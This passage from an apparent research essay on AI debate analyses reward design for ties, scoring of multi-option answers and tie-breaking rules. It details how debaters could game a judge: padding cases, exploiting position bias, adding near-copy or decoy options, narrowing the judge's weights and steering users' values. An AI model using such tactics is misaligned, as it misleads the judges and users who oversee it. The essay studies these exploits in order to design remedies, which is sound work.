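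Other results are more likely to carry over to debate because they follow from the payoffs. A weak team with a 20% chance of winning still prefers a draw when t is 0.33, and Shepotylo (2010), in *Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer*, notes that lesser clubs continued to emphasise defence after wins became worth three points. He also warns that the rule penalises good matches that end in draws and encourages teams to trade points. Two teams that draw both of their matches get two points each, but if they arrange to win one each, they get three. Debaters who get 0.3 for a tie could also gain by taking turns to win.

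The larger reward for winning also encouraged teams to spoil their opponents' play. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, compared teams' behaviour in the league with their behaviour in a competition whose rewards had not changed. It found that teams attacked more after the change but also committed substantially more sabotage. *The effect of incentives on sabotage*, by Del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010), found a similar pattern in Spain among teams that were already winning, which now lost two points instead of one if their opponent equalised. Likewise, a debater who is ahead loses 0.7 by tying if a tie earns 0.3, but 0.5 if a tie earns 0.5, so the lower tie reward gives it more to gain from misleading attacks on a rival who is catching up.

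Ireland tried a more elaborate system in the 1981/82 season, giving home teams three points for a win and one for a draw, but away teams four and two. The league wanted visiting teams to attack more. Dargahi and Reilly found no fall in draws and no effect on the visitors' scoring, but a modest rise in goals by home teams. They explain this mainly by loss aversion. The result is also consistent with the points ratios, since a draw was still worth half a win to the visitors but had fallen to a third of a win for the home side.

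The closest football example of rewarding only some ties is Bulgaria's league, which gave no points for goalless draws in the mid-1980s. According to *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws*, systems like this one reduced draws to the expected level or below. A similar rule for debate would reward a tie only when the debaters had given a reason for it. Two teams that wanted a draw could still let each other score once, and two debaters could likewise learn to recite a standard reason, so the judge would also have to check the reason.

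There is very little evidence on what debaters themselves learn when ties earn reward. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs on mathematics problems, where a draw between a right and a wrong answer is never correct. To test the effect directly, researchers could train debaters with ties worth 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6 on questions whose correct verdicts are known, including some true ties. This would show whether false ties become more common at 0.6 and false winners at 0.3, as expected from the payoffs.

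## How can a judge score an answer that names several options?

A list can leave out an option that belongs on it or include one that doesn't, and a useful score has to discourage both errors. If a judge gives full marks to every list that contains a good option, a debater does best by listing everything. If the judge strongly favours short lists, a debater does best by naming a single winner, even when other options are just as acceptable. To keep the game zero-sum, Bob can receive 1 minus Alice's score.

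The right score depends on why the answer is a list. Sometimes only one option is right, and a debater lists several because nobody knows which it is. In the health-service case, the list itself is the right answer, because A and C are each best under some permissible weighting.

### One right answer that nobody knows yet

Machine-learning researchers already score lists of the first kind. A classifier is a program that assigns things to categories, such as patients to diseases, and some classifiers name several categories when the right one is uncertain. The simplest score, discounted accuracy, gives a list of m options 1/m if it contains the right one and 0 if it doesn't, so a correct list of two earns 0.5.

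*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game. A bookmaker accepts bets only on single options and pays 1 for a correct bet. A bettor with a list of m options can pick one at random, which earns 1/m on average if the list contains the right answer. If the bettor favours some options, the average is lower when the right answer is one they pick less often. The most the bettor can guarantee is therefore 1/m, so the list scores 1/m.

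Discounted accuracy never gives a debater a reason to prefer a list. A list's expected score is the average probability of the options on it, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely one. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, give the example of ten options that each have a 10% chance of being right. The expected score is 0.1 whether a debater lists all ten or names only one.

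Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, illustrate the problem with two doctors who can't tell whether a patient is ill. One guesses at random, and the other always answers "healthy or ill". Both score 0.5 on average, although only the second admits to not knowing. A risk-averse hospital should prefer the second doctor, who scores exactly 0.5 every time, while the first scores either 0 or 1.

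In *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (2012), Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá therefore combine discounted accuracy with a measure of how much the user dislikes risk. The two usual versions, u65 and u80, take their names from what a correct list of two earns, 0.65 or 0.80. For a correct list of m options,

u65 = 1.6/m − 0.6/m² and u80 = 2.2/m − 1.2/m².

A correct single answer still earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. These scores are still commonly used, according to *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026).

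A list's expected score is the score for a correct list of that length multiplied by the probability that the list contains the right option. If only two options are possible, a debater should list both when less than 65% sure of the likelier one under u65, or less than 80% sure under u80. If more than two are possible, listing the two likeliest has a higher expected score than naming only the likeliest when the second is at least 54% as likely as the first under u65, or more than 25% as likely under u80.

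Suppose a debate is about which policy will prevent the most deaths next year. Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is E, a 25% chance that it is A and a 15% chance that it is B.

| Alice's answer | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| E and A | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| E, A and B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

She should name E alone under the first two scores and list E and A under u80. Her beliefs are the same in each case, so a user who reads her answer needs to know which score she was trained on.

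The choice of score can also decide whether lists beat single answers. Corani and Antonucci tested a classifier on 40 data sets. In about 6% of cases, it named several categories because the most likely one depended on how much initial weight it gave each of the models it combined. A version that always named one category was right in only 52% of these cases, compared with 83% of the rest. The lists contained the right category 90% of the time and had 2.3 categories on average. If seven in ten of them had two categories and the rest had three, the lists would score roughly 0.4 under discounted accuracy, 0.54 under u65 and 0.67 under u80. Single answers would score 0.52 under all three, so the lists would do worse under discounted accuracy but better under u65 and u80.

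Risk aversion is a weak reason to use u65 or u80 in training. Zaffalon and colleagues show that the advantage of lists shrinks as the number of predictions grows, because good and bad luck average out. One unlucky guess matters little to a developer who trains on thousands of debates, but a user may ask only once. The extra reward for a list should therefore reflect what the list is worth to the user.

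Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier*, propose finding out how much a user values a correct pair by showing them the results of two classifiers and asking which is better. For example, one classifier might always give a single answer and be right 80% of the time, while the other gives a correct single answer 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time. The two are equally good if a correct pair is worth 0.75 of a correct single answer. A user who prefers the second classifier values a pair at more than that, and the next question can halve the remaining range. If the user answers consistently, four questions narrow the value from somewhere between 0.5 and 1 to a range about 0.03 wide.

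The procedure assumes that only the length of a correct list matters. Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that this may be false. If the right answer is "car", a user may prefer a list of three vehicles to a shorter list of a car and an animal. They also note that a long wrong list can be better than a short wrong one, because the user can tell from its length not to rely on it.

### When the right answer is a list

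These scores encourage debaters to name a single winner even when A and C are both right. A debater who names only A earns 1, while one who correctly lists both earns 0.5, 0.65 or 0.80. The judge needs to compare the debater's whole list with a reference list that contains all the right options and no others.

The simplest comparison divides the number of options on both lists by the number on at least one. If the reference list is A and C, the answer "A" shares one option out of two and scores 0.5. The trade-off frontier (A, B, C and E) shares two out of four and also scores 0.5. A false single winner and a frontier that nobody has narrowed down therefore get the same score, although they mislead the user in opposite ways. F1, a score from research on search engines, has the same problem, since it gives both answers 0.67.

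To treat the two mistakes differently, a developer can use

score = hits / (hits + a × omissions + b × extras),

where hits are the options on both lists, omissions are missing options and extras are options that don't belong. Setting a and b to 1 gives the simple overlap score.

| Reported list | Equal penalties (a = 1, b = 1) | Omissions count double (a = 2, b = 1) | Extras count double (a = 1, b = 2) |
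|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C, E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Listing all five policies scores higher than naming only A if an omission counts twice as much as an extra. If extras count double instead, naming only A scores higher than reporting the frontier and the same as adding B to the correct list.

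The penalties also affect whether a debater includes an option she is unsure about. Suppose Alice knows that A belongs but isn't sure about C, because the judge hasn't decided whether benefit may count for less than half the weight. With equal penalties, she should include C if she thinks it is more than 50% likely to belong. Doubling the penalty for omissions lowers this threshold only to 43%, and doubling the penalty for extras raises it to 57%.

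A developer who wants more control can subtract a fixed penalty for each mistake. If the penalty is a for omitting an option that belongs and b for including one that doesn't, a debater should include an option when its chance of belonging is above b/(a + b). Making the penalty for omissions four times as large as the penalty for extras puts the threshold at 20%.

The people who will use the list should set these penalties, because the harm from each mistake depends on how they use the list. A committee that will examine every option can tolerate a few extras. Patients who can choose only from the list are worse off if an acceptable treatment is missing. Developers could show users pairs of imperfect lists and ask which they prefer, much as Lopes de Souza and colleagues do with classifiers. They should fix the penalties before the debate, since each debater would otherwise argue for penalties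 that favor its own list.

Counting mistakes also ignores how bad each one is. Adding B to the correct list brings the same penalty as adding D, although B comes within half a point of the best policy at one permissible weight and D never comes closer than 1.5 points. The judge could make the penalty for an extra option depend on its smallest gap from the best policy. E's smallest gap is 0.53, so the penalty for listing it would be about the same as for B.

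### Scoring a range of probabilities

Weather forecasters don't need a reference answer to reward honesty, because they can wait and see whether it rains. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and reports r, the expected penalty is

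p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is lowest when r equals p. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

A forecaster who can say only that the chance is between 50% and 70% is harder to score. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, consider using the top of the range to calculate the penalty if the event happens and the bottom if it doesn't. The forecaster can then avoid any penalty by reporting 0% to 100%, just as a debater can list every option. They also try adding the width of the range to the penalty. A range of 25% to 75% then gets a penalty of 0.5625 whatever happens, while a flat 50% gets only 0.25, so the forecaster does better by pretending to be precise.

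They prove that no strictly proper score for ranges exists under these conditions:

- The score is a single number and changes continuously with the forecast.
- The forecaster's way of choosing between reports reduces to maximising the expected score when the range shrinks to one probability.
- When comparing two reports, the forecaster never rules out one whose penalty is at least as low as the other's in every outcome.

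We can see why by plotting each forecast by its two penalties, one for rain and one for no rain. The single probabilities form a continuous curve. If a range lies on or above this curve, some single probability does at least as well in both cases, so the forecaster has no reason to report the range. If the range lies below the curve, some forecaster with a precise belief would do better by dishonestly reporting the range. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem, which Seidenfeld and colleagues published in a journal in 2012.

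Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a similar result from a different definition. They require an honest report to score at least as well as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's range, and strictly better under at least one. No score meets both requirements, and a score that meets only the first must give every forecast the same reward.

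Seidenfeld and colleagues get around their result by using two scores in order of priority. The first rewards honesty about the bottom of the range, and the second rewards honesty about the top but only breaks ties. This works for forecasters who judge each report by its worst expected score. But the usual training methods need a single reward, and adding the two scores brings the problem back. A forecaster who knows nothing would then get a larger penalty for honestly reporting 0% to 100% (2) than for reporting 50% (1.5).

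Singh and colleagues use a lottery instead.

1. The person who will act on the forecast announces the odds of using each possible way of averaging the range into one probability.
2. The forecaster reports a range without knowing which average the lottery will select.
3. The lottery selects one, and the person takes the action that looks best at the resulting probability.
4. The forecaster receives a share of what that action turns out to be worth.

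For this to be strictly proper, every average must have some chance of selection, and there must be exactly one best action for each probability. The forecaster must also use the announced odds to evaluate its own range. The condition on actions is hard to meet. With only five policies to choose from, many different probabilities lead to the same choice, and the payment doesn't distinguish between them.

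Even when the conditions hold, the incentive may be weak. Suppose the action is to state a probability, the payment depends on the Brier score, and every average between the two ends is equally likely. A forecaster whose honest range is 50% to 70% can report just 60%, which adds only about 0.003 to an expected penalty of about 0.24. Training might be slow to pick up such a small difference. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

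Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) prove a related limit for questions with several correct answers in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*. Under mild conditions, if some score rewards naming any one of the correct answers, no score can reward naming exactly the full set. Suppose the task is to name the most likely outcome, or all of them if several are equally likely. When X is slightly more likely than Y, naming X alone must have the best expected score. Expected scores change smoothly as X's lead shrinks to zero, so at an exact tie, naming X alone must still do as well as naming both.

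These limits concern scores that depend on an observed outcome, so they don't carry over directly to a range of weightings. A rain forecast can be checked against the weather, but no future event will show that medical benefit deserves 0.55 of the weight. The lottery can't score a range of weightings either, because its payment also depends on an outcome. If the people affected have agreed on a range, the judge can penalise the distance between each end of the reported range and the corresponding end of the agreed range. The impossibility results do matter when a debater reports a range of probabilities for a fact, such as whether a policy will reduce deaths.

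### Where could a reference list come from?

Developers could ask a panel of people which options are acceptable, but the result depends on how developers combine the answers. Suppose each of 20 members has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting E. If one vote is enough to list an option, E is listed 64% of the time. If the panel must be unanimous and each member has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting C, C is left out 64% of the time. A majority rule nearly eliminates both errors, but it drops any option that only 40% of members accept, even if their reasons are good. Debaters trained on such lists would learn to leave out minority views.

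Panels whose members name only their favourites cause a different problem. Suppose the members' weightings are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.7, so two thirds choose A and one third choose C. If the judge picks a member at random and treats their choice as the right answer, a debater who names A alone has an expected score of 0.667. A debater who lists A and C scores 0.65 under u65 and 0.80 under u80. Training with u65 would therefore teach debaters to report a false winner, though the advantage of doing so is only about 0.017.

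If people have agreed on the scores and the permissible weightings, a computer can calculate the list reliably, and with little enough computation to provide thousands of training questions. But any mistake in the agreement affects every question that uses it. If the agreed range starts at 0.51 instead of 0.4, C disappears from the reference list, and debaters learn to favour benefit whenever the two criteria conflict. If the weighted sum is the wrong formula, they may learn never to list a compromise such as B.

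The third source is the list that remains after a debate, once Bob has no more challenges. This needs no panel and can handle new questions, but any mistakes the debaters miss become part of the standard for later training. Suppose 1,000 proposed lists include 100 with an extra option and 100 others with a missing one. If Bob catches 90% of the extras and 60% of the omissions, 10 lists still have an extra and 40 still have an omission. Debaters trained on these lists would learn to leave options out, and if the same model plays Bob, he may become even worse at noticing omissions. Developers could measure this by running the same debates on questions whose correct lists they can calculate, and counting extras and omissions separately.

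## Who or what picks from the list, and how can debaters exploit it?

A health service that receives a correct list of policies A and C still has to adopt one of them. If debaters know how it will choose, they can tailor their arguments to that method and neglect the merits of the policies. According to Wang, an AI agent that has identified a choice as hard can hand it to a human, pick arbitrarily, or form a preference of its own by revising its objectives.

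### Handing the choice to a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines that make choices for people should be able to recognise when options are on a par. According to Wang, Chang wants the machine to stop and wait for human input when this happens.

Her argument depends on when a coin flip is acceptable. If a choice is very uncertain, she compares the options to two black boxes and allows a coin flip. She also allows one if the options can't be compared at all, or if a vague concept leaves it indeterminate which to choose. But if the options are on a par, she thinks nothing about how they relate to each other makes a coin flip permissible. This claim doesn't cover outside reasons for flipping a coin, such as saving time.

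If she is right, the reason given for an explicit tie affects how the user may break it. The user could flip a coin after a report that A and C are incomparable, but not after a report that they are on a par. Her view of uncertainty seems hasty, though, because a user who is 67% confident that A is better should choose A rather than toss a coin.

Unlike a coin, a person can also commit to an option. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, by Cheng, reports on a February 2025 talk by Chang, who thinks people facing a hard choice either commit or drift. On her view, if Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners, a woman who commits to a life with Harry makes him the best partner for her, but if she drifts into a relationship with him, the three remain on a par. Chang says a machine could predict such a commitment but couldn't make it for the person.

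In an interview a year later, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares AI that settles hard choices to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be a good one, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. She admits that teaching AI to recognise hard choices will be expensive. Oxford's Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the publicly funded research project she now leads on such a design.

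Most of Chang's examples of commitment concern a person's own life, and the idea is harder to apply to a health service. A manager who commits to equal access may gain a reason to choose C, but patients who would have done better under A don't obviously gain a reason to accept that choice. For public decisions, a better argument for human involvement is that some people have the authority to make the choice and have to answer for it.

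Wang's main objection is that people are often too slow. A self-driving car might meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. He expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. He thinks hard choices deserve most attention where decisions are infrequent and nobody has to rush them.

A committee can choose from the list when the debate is about an allocation policy, since a health service can easily wait a week for the decision. Having people choose is less practical in training. If a developer runs 10,000 debates and 30% end in ties, people would have to make 3,000 choices. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of work, and most of those choices would affect nobody.

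Adding a person can also create problems. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a trap in which policymakers try to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the decision. They argue that the law rarely accounts for how the human and the machine affect each other. In a debate, for example, the person choosing between A and C may have just read two skilled attempts at persuasion.

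### Picking at random or revising the objectives

Wang grants that random choice is fast, uses few resources and may be fairer, though it often seems wrong for a choice as serious as the one Sartre's student faced. He also points out that random choice breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which partly releases the agent from accountability.

Breaking that link has an advantage in a debate because, if a coin decides between A and C, neither debater can influence the choice by flattering the judge or writing better prose. They can still influence which options are on the list.

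Some systems avoid ties without anyone deciding how to break them. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, explain that many AI classifiers combine the votes of several neural networks. An odd number of networks guarantees a winner when there are two possible answers.

That is convenient when one answer is right, as when the networks decide whether a tumour is cancerous. But it would defeat the purpose of Wang's ensemble, in which each member scores the policies with a different permissible weighting. If three members weighted benefit at 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7, A would win by two votes to one. If the middle weight were 0.45, C would win by the same margin. Whoever picked the middle weight would therefore have broken the tie, possibly without realising it.

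The third option is for the AI agent to reconsider what it wants until it prefers one of the policies. Wang says no known technology lets an agent do this as people do. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only within learning procedures that humans designed for human purposes. Swanepoel and Corks also argue that current AI can't create its own reasons to break a tie. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) reach a similar conclusion about fully autonomous robots.

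Even if it became possible, Wang sees several risks:

- The agent's revised goals might conflict with those of the people it serves. Allowing revisions only within set limits would reduce the danger, but it may be hard to say where the limits lie.
- Some choices between values may belong to humans even if an AI agent is able to make them.
- People already struggle to explain AI decisions, and changing objectives would make this harder.

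He still sees a possible case for it where a human would be too slow and a random choice would be inappropriate. If people ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, he thinks the agents would have to resolve those choices themselves. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Debate adds another risk, because debaters can manipulate how a judge revises its objectives. Suppose Alice persuades the judge to narrow its range of weights from 0.4–0.7 to 0.55–0.7. A then beats C in this debate. If the judge keeps the new range, options with more benefit will also win later debates that should have ended in ties. A developer who allows such revisions should at least reset the judge after each debate.

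### Five tie-breaking rules

Most systems will use some simpler rule, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Each of the following rules gives debaters something to exploit.

| When options tie, choose | How a debater can exploit it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The first one listed | Get its option to the top of the list | Shuffle the list after the debate |
| The one with the longer or more polished case | Write more, or write better, without adding evidence | Choose without looking at the arguments |
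| The status quo | Argue for a tie instead of a win | Count the real cost of change in the scores |
| One at random | Add near copies of its option | Draw a weighting instead of an option |
| The one with any extra advantage | Find a trivial advantage | Require an advantage large enough to settle the comparison |

**First listed.** Model judges can favour an answer because of its position even when nobody has told them to. If the rule is to pick the first option, a debater who speaks first or controls the numbering wins every tie. Alphabetical order is no safer if debaters can name their own options. Shuffling the list solves the problem by making the choice random, so the developer might as well call the rule random selection.

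A judge who has to name a winner and sees no difference between the options may choose the side with the longer or more polished case. Suppose 30% of debates are ties and the longer case always wins them. A debater who always writes more gets 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 points per debate from ties, compared with 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 under a coin flip. The extra length adds 0.15 points per debate, although it is no evidence about the options.

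That is a large incentive. To gain as much by arguing better in the other 70% of debates, the debater would have to raise its chance of winning them from 50% to about 71%. If both sides learn to write more, neither keeps the advantage, but the judge has to read longer debates, and either side would be at a disadvantage if it alone went back to writing less.

A length limit, like the one Kenton and colleagues placed on critiques, removes part of the incentive, but debaters still compete on polish. Once the judge has declared that A and C tie, it is safer to choose between them without considering what each debater wrote.

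**Keeping the status quo** whenever it is on the list avoids disruption, and a health service may have good reasons to do so. But the debater defending the current policy then only has to get it onto the list. Suppose the current policy is C and the permissible weights run from 0.55 to 0.7, so A is better. If Bob persuades the judge to allow a weight of 0.49 as well, C joins the list and stays in force without Bob having to show that it is better than A. Under a coin flip, the same argument would give C only a 50% chance.

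It would be better to treat the harm from switching as one of the facts in the debate. If switching to A would disrupt treatment and lower A's benefit score from 9 to 8.5, A would score 2 + 6.5w, where w is the weight on benefit. A would then overtake C at a weight of about 0.52 instead of 0.5. The debaters can dispute that harm with evidence, and the judge should not favour C a second time just because it is already in place.

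When a fair coin picks from the list, the length, order and style of the options don't affect the choice. A losing debater can still gain by confusing the judge into declaring a tie. The flip is fair only if nobody can predict or repeat it, so it should happen after the list is final and use a source of randomness that neither debater controls. Even then, a debater can improve its chances by adding options.

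Irving and colleagues let Bob break a tie between Alaska and Bali by finding an advantage that nothing offsets. A careless version of this rule would accept any further advantage, however small. Bob might point out that C needs a slightly shorter application form. Alice could answer with an equally trivial advantage of A, and whoever spoke last would win.

This rule works for options that are exactly equal, but a small improvement can't settle a choice between options on a par. The judge should check whether the advantage is enough at every permissible weighting. Suppose an extra advantage adds the same number of points at every weight. A trails C by 1.4 points at a weight of 0.4, so A needs more than 1.4 extra points to win. C would need more than 2.8, because it trails A by that much at a weight of 0.7.

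### How a near copy shifts the odds

Suppose a coin decides between A and C, so each has a 50% chance. Alice, who supports A, proposes a slightly different version of it that scores 8.9 for benefit and 2.12 for equal access. Call it A2. At weight w on benefit,

A2 = 2.12 + 6.78w, A = 2 + 7w and C = 9 − 7w.

A2 beats C when w is above about 0.499 and beats A when w is below about 0.545, so it is best between those weights and belongs on the list. Its largest lead over both is only about 0.01 points.

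A random pick from the list is now equally likely to be A, A2 or C. The chance of picking a policy like A has risen from one half to two thirds, although patients would hardly notice the difference between A and A2. If the list had nine such versions plus C, the chance would be 90%. Bob can't remove A2 by showing that it is never best, because it sometimes is.

One remedy is to group options that are nearly the same, toss a coin between the groups, and then choose within the winning group. The scores of A and A2 differ by at most about 0.03 at every permissible weight, so a threshold of 0.1 would group them together. C would be in its own group and keep its 50% chance. But Alice could design another version of A whose scores differ by slightly more than the threshold.

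The judge can avoid a threshold by picking a random weighting instead of a random option, and choosing the policy that is best at that weighting. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely, A has a 66.7% chance of being chosen before Alice adds A2. Afterwards, A and A2 together have a 66.9% chance, so adding the copy barely helps her.

However, this method gives A twice the chance of C from the start, and the odds depend on the exact limits of the range. If Alice persuades the judge to raise the upper limit from 0.7 to 0.8, A's chance rises to 75%, whereas it would stay at 50% in a draw from the list. Drawing a weighting works better when the range is fixed before the debate. If the debaters can contest the range, grouping the options is probably safer.

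### What is known about rules for choosing the winner

Heckett and Conitzer's *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies such rules mathematically. The debate's organizer knows which situations are possible and how likely each is, but not which one is real. The real situation limits what each debater can truthfully present. Before the debate, the organizer announces a rule that gives each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. A rule's error measures how much the organizer loses when the wrong side wins.

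Calculating the error of a given rule is computationally easy, but deciding whether a zero-error rule exists is NP-complete, so no fast method is known. This is true whether or not the debaters know which arguments their opponent has.

A good rule can still exist when the side that should win has many more arguments available. In the example of the two economists, one has 32 historical cases that support her, the other has 8, and each must present four. The politician doesn't know which economist has more. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule would pick the one with more cases at least 99.99% of the time.

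The proof uses rules that look arbitrary. The politician highlights some sets of four cases at random and favours an economist who can present a highlighted set. If both can, the politician picks the winner using a table, also drawn up at random in advance, that lists a winner for each pair of sets. The economist with more cases has far more sets to choose from, so she can usually find one that beats anything her opponent can present. To do this, she needs to know which cases her opponent has.

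When debaters don't know each other's arguments, the person can rank all possible arguments at random and let the side with the higher-ranked argument win. If the side that should win has 10,000 arguments and the other has 100, the wrong side wins one time in 101. This guarantee weakens as the numbers get closer, and with equal numbers it is no better than a coin flip. Heckett and Conitzer also construct a case in which a rule that sometimes flips a coin has an error of 0.05, while every rule without coin flips has an error of at least 0.056.

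These results don't cover explicit ties. The two chances of winning must add up to 1, so every debate produces a winner, even if only by coin flip. If the person has no preference about who wins, either result counts as zero error. A rule that always gave ties to the longer case would therefore have zero error on those debates, even though it would mislead the user and train debaters to write more.

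Extending the model to ties would require a third verdict, a penalty for naming a winner when neither option is better, and a different assumption about evidence. An economist with four times as many supporting cases is probably right about what usually happened, but having more arguments for A than for C doesn't show that A is better, because more people may have studied medical benefit.

### Losing value through repeated choices

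Breaking each tie separately can leave a user worse off than before. Suppose the health service uses the improved version of A from the small-improvement test. It ties with C, so the service may switch to C. Someone later proposes plain A, which also ties with C, so the service may switch again. It would then have plain A, which is 0.2 points worse than the improved A at every weighting.

Neither switch looked like a mistake, because each time the new policy was as permissible as the old one. The loss occurs because parity isn't transitive. The improved A is on a par with C, and C is on a par with plain A, but the improved A is better than plain A. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that this feature of parity creates an extra difficulty for robots that doesn't arise under other theories of hard choices.

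If the service settles both ties by coin flip, it makes both switches a quarter of the time. An adversary who controls what comes up for debate can raise those odds by proposing the same switch until it wins the coin flip. If the adversary repeated the whole sequence with a slightly worse version of A each time, the service would lose another 0.2 points per round, or 1 point after five rounds.

The service can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse, at every permissible weighting, than one it has already given up. It may still switch from the improved A to C, but it may not then switch to plain A. If it stays with C, its final option isn't clearly worse than the one it started with.

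The drawback is that the service has to remember its past choices and let them restrict its later ones. If two health services both use C today and are offered plain A, only the one that has never used the improved A could accept. If a drug needed for the improved A is no longer available, the restriction may serve no purpose, since plain A and C are now the only options and neither is better.

Debaters could exploit this rule too. Bob, who supports C, might propose an unrealistically good version of A and hope that it loses the coin toss. If the service treats that version as an option it gave up, he has ruled out the real A permanently. The rule should therefore count only options that the service could have had.

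A person who commits to C in Chang's sense needs such a rule less, because the commitment gives them a reason to refuse plain A. An agent that only tosses coins has no such reason, so it needs the rule.

### Manipulating the person who chooses

Giving the list to a human stops debaters from exploiting a mechanical rule, but they can still affect what the person sees.

One way debaters can influence the choice is to add a decoy, an option that makes another look better. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) showed that people can become more likely to choose a product when researchers add another that is worse than that product but not worse than its rival. In the health-service case, D could act as a decoy for B, because B beats D on both criteria while A and C don't. E could similarly help A, because choosing A over E gives up only 0.1 points of benefit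 for 2 points of equal access.

Later research suggests that the attraction effect is unreliable. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) found it reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that it appears mainly when numbers describe every feature of the products, and that pictures or verbal descriptions often weaken or remove it.

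These were mostly consumer choices, so we don't know how large the effect would be on a health committee. But decoys seem to work best when options are presented in a table of scores, as they could be in a report. Asking an AI model to choose instead may not help, since *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) found decoy effects in language models, especially after they had been trained to follow instructions.

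The simplest protection is to leave out options that are never best, which removes both D and E. A trade-off frontier removes D but keeps E, so a committee that wants to see the whole frontier should first look at A and C without E.

Near copies can survive this filter. A near copy of a policy helps that policy in a random draw but can defeat it in a simple vote by a human committee. Suppose six of ten members prefer policies like A and four prefer C. A wins if only A and C are on the list. But if Bob adds A2, a near copy of A, and three of A's supporters choose it, C wins with four votes to three each for A and A2. The committee can prevent this by voting on each pair of policies, since A would still beat C by six votes to four.

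The order of the list matters most when people stop reading early. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) explains that stopping early can be rational because, once someone has found a good enough option, looking for a better one may not be worth the effort. A reader who would accept either A or C and stops at the first acceptable policy will take whichever is listed first. Showing different committee members different orders prevents one debater from gaining this advantage with all of them. Two options are also easy to present side by side, whereas a list of 20 would leave much more room for manipulation.

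Villiger argues that people can rationally restrict themselves to the options an AI system suggests, even though a better one may exist, but he assumes that the AI is unbiased. If a debater gains from hiding an option, a user who trusts the list to save time will choose from the remaining options and never learn that another existed. The final report should name every option the debate considered and briefly explain each exclusion, so that the user can check any that seem surprising.

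A debater could also influence the person's values. Villiger notes that a recommendation system can become more accurate by changing what people like instead of predicting it better. If the system keeps suggesting the same kind of film, viewers may come to enjoy that kind, partly because people tend to like what they see often. Similarly, a system that always described A in warmer terms could gradually make its users care more about medical benefit, and its later recommendations would look as if they suited those users well.

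Steering by a debater is especially hard to detect in a hard choice. Villiger thinks AI can help people commit to an option by helping them create new reasons for it, perhaps by discussing what they care about. But a debater who supports A could use the same conversation to steer the user towards A. If the user commits, Chang's view implies that A has become the better choice for that person. Checking the choice afterwards wouldn't reveal a mistake, so the user would need to know who had guided the conversation and what they stood to gain.

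Developers can remove much of the incentive by making the debaters' reward depend on whether the list is accurate and not on which option the user picks. Alice would then gain nothing in training when the user picks A over C. Any help with the final choice should come from a separate system that has no stake in the debate, and the user should be able to see the list before talking to it. This doesn't protect against a model that favours A for some other reason, such as a bias from earlier training. Developers could test for this by swapping the labels and order of the options and checking whether users still choose the same policy about as often.
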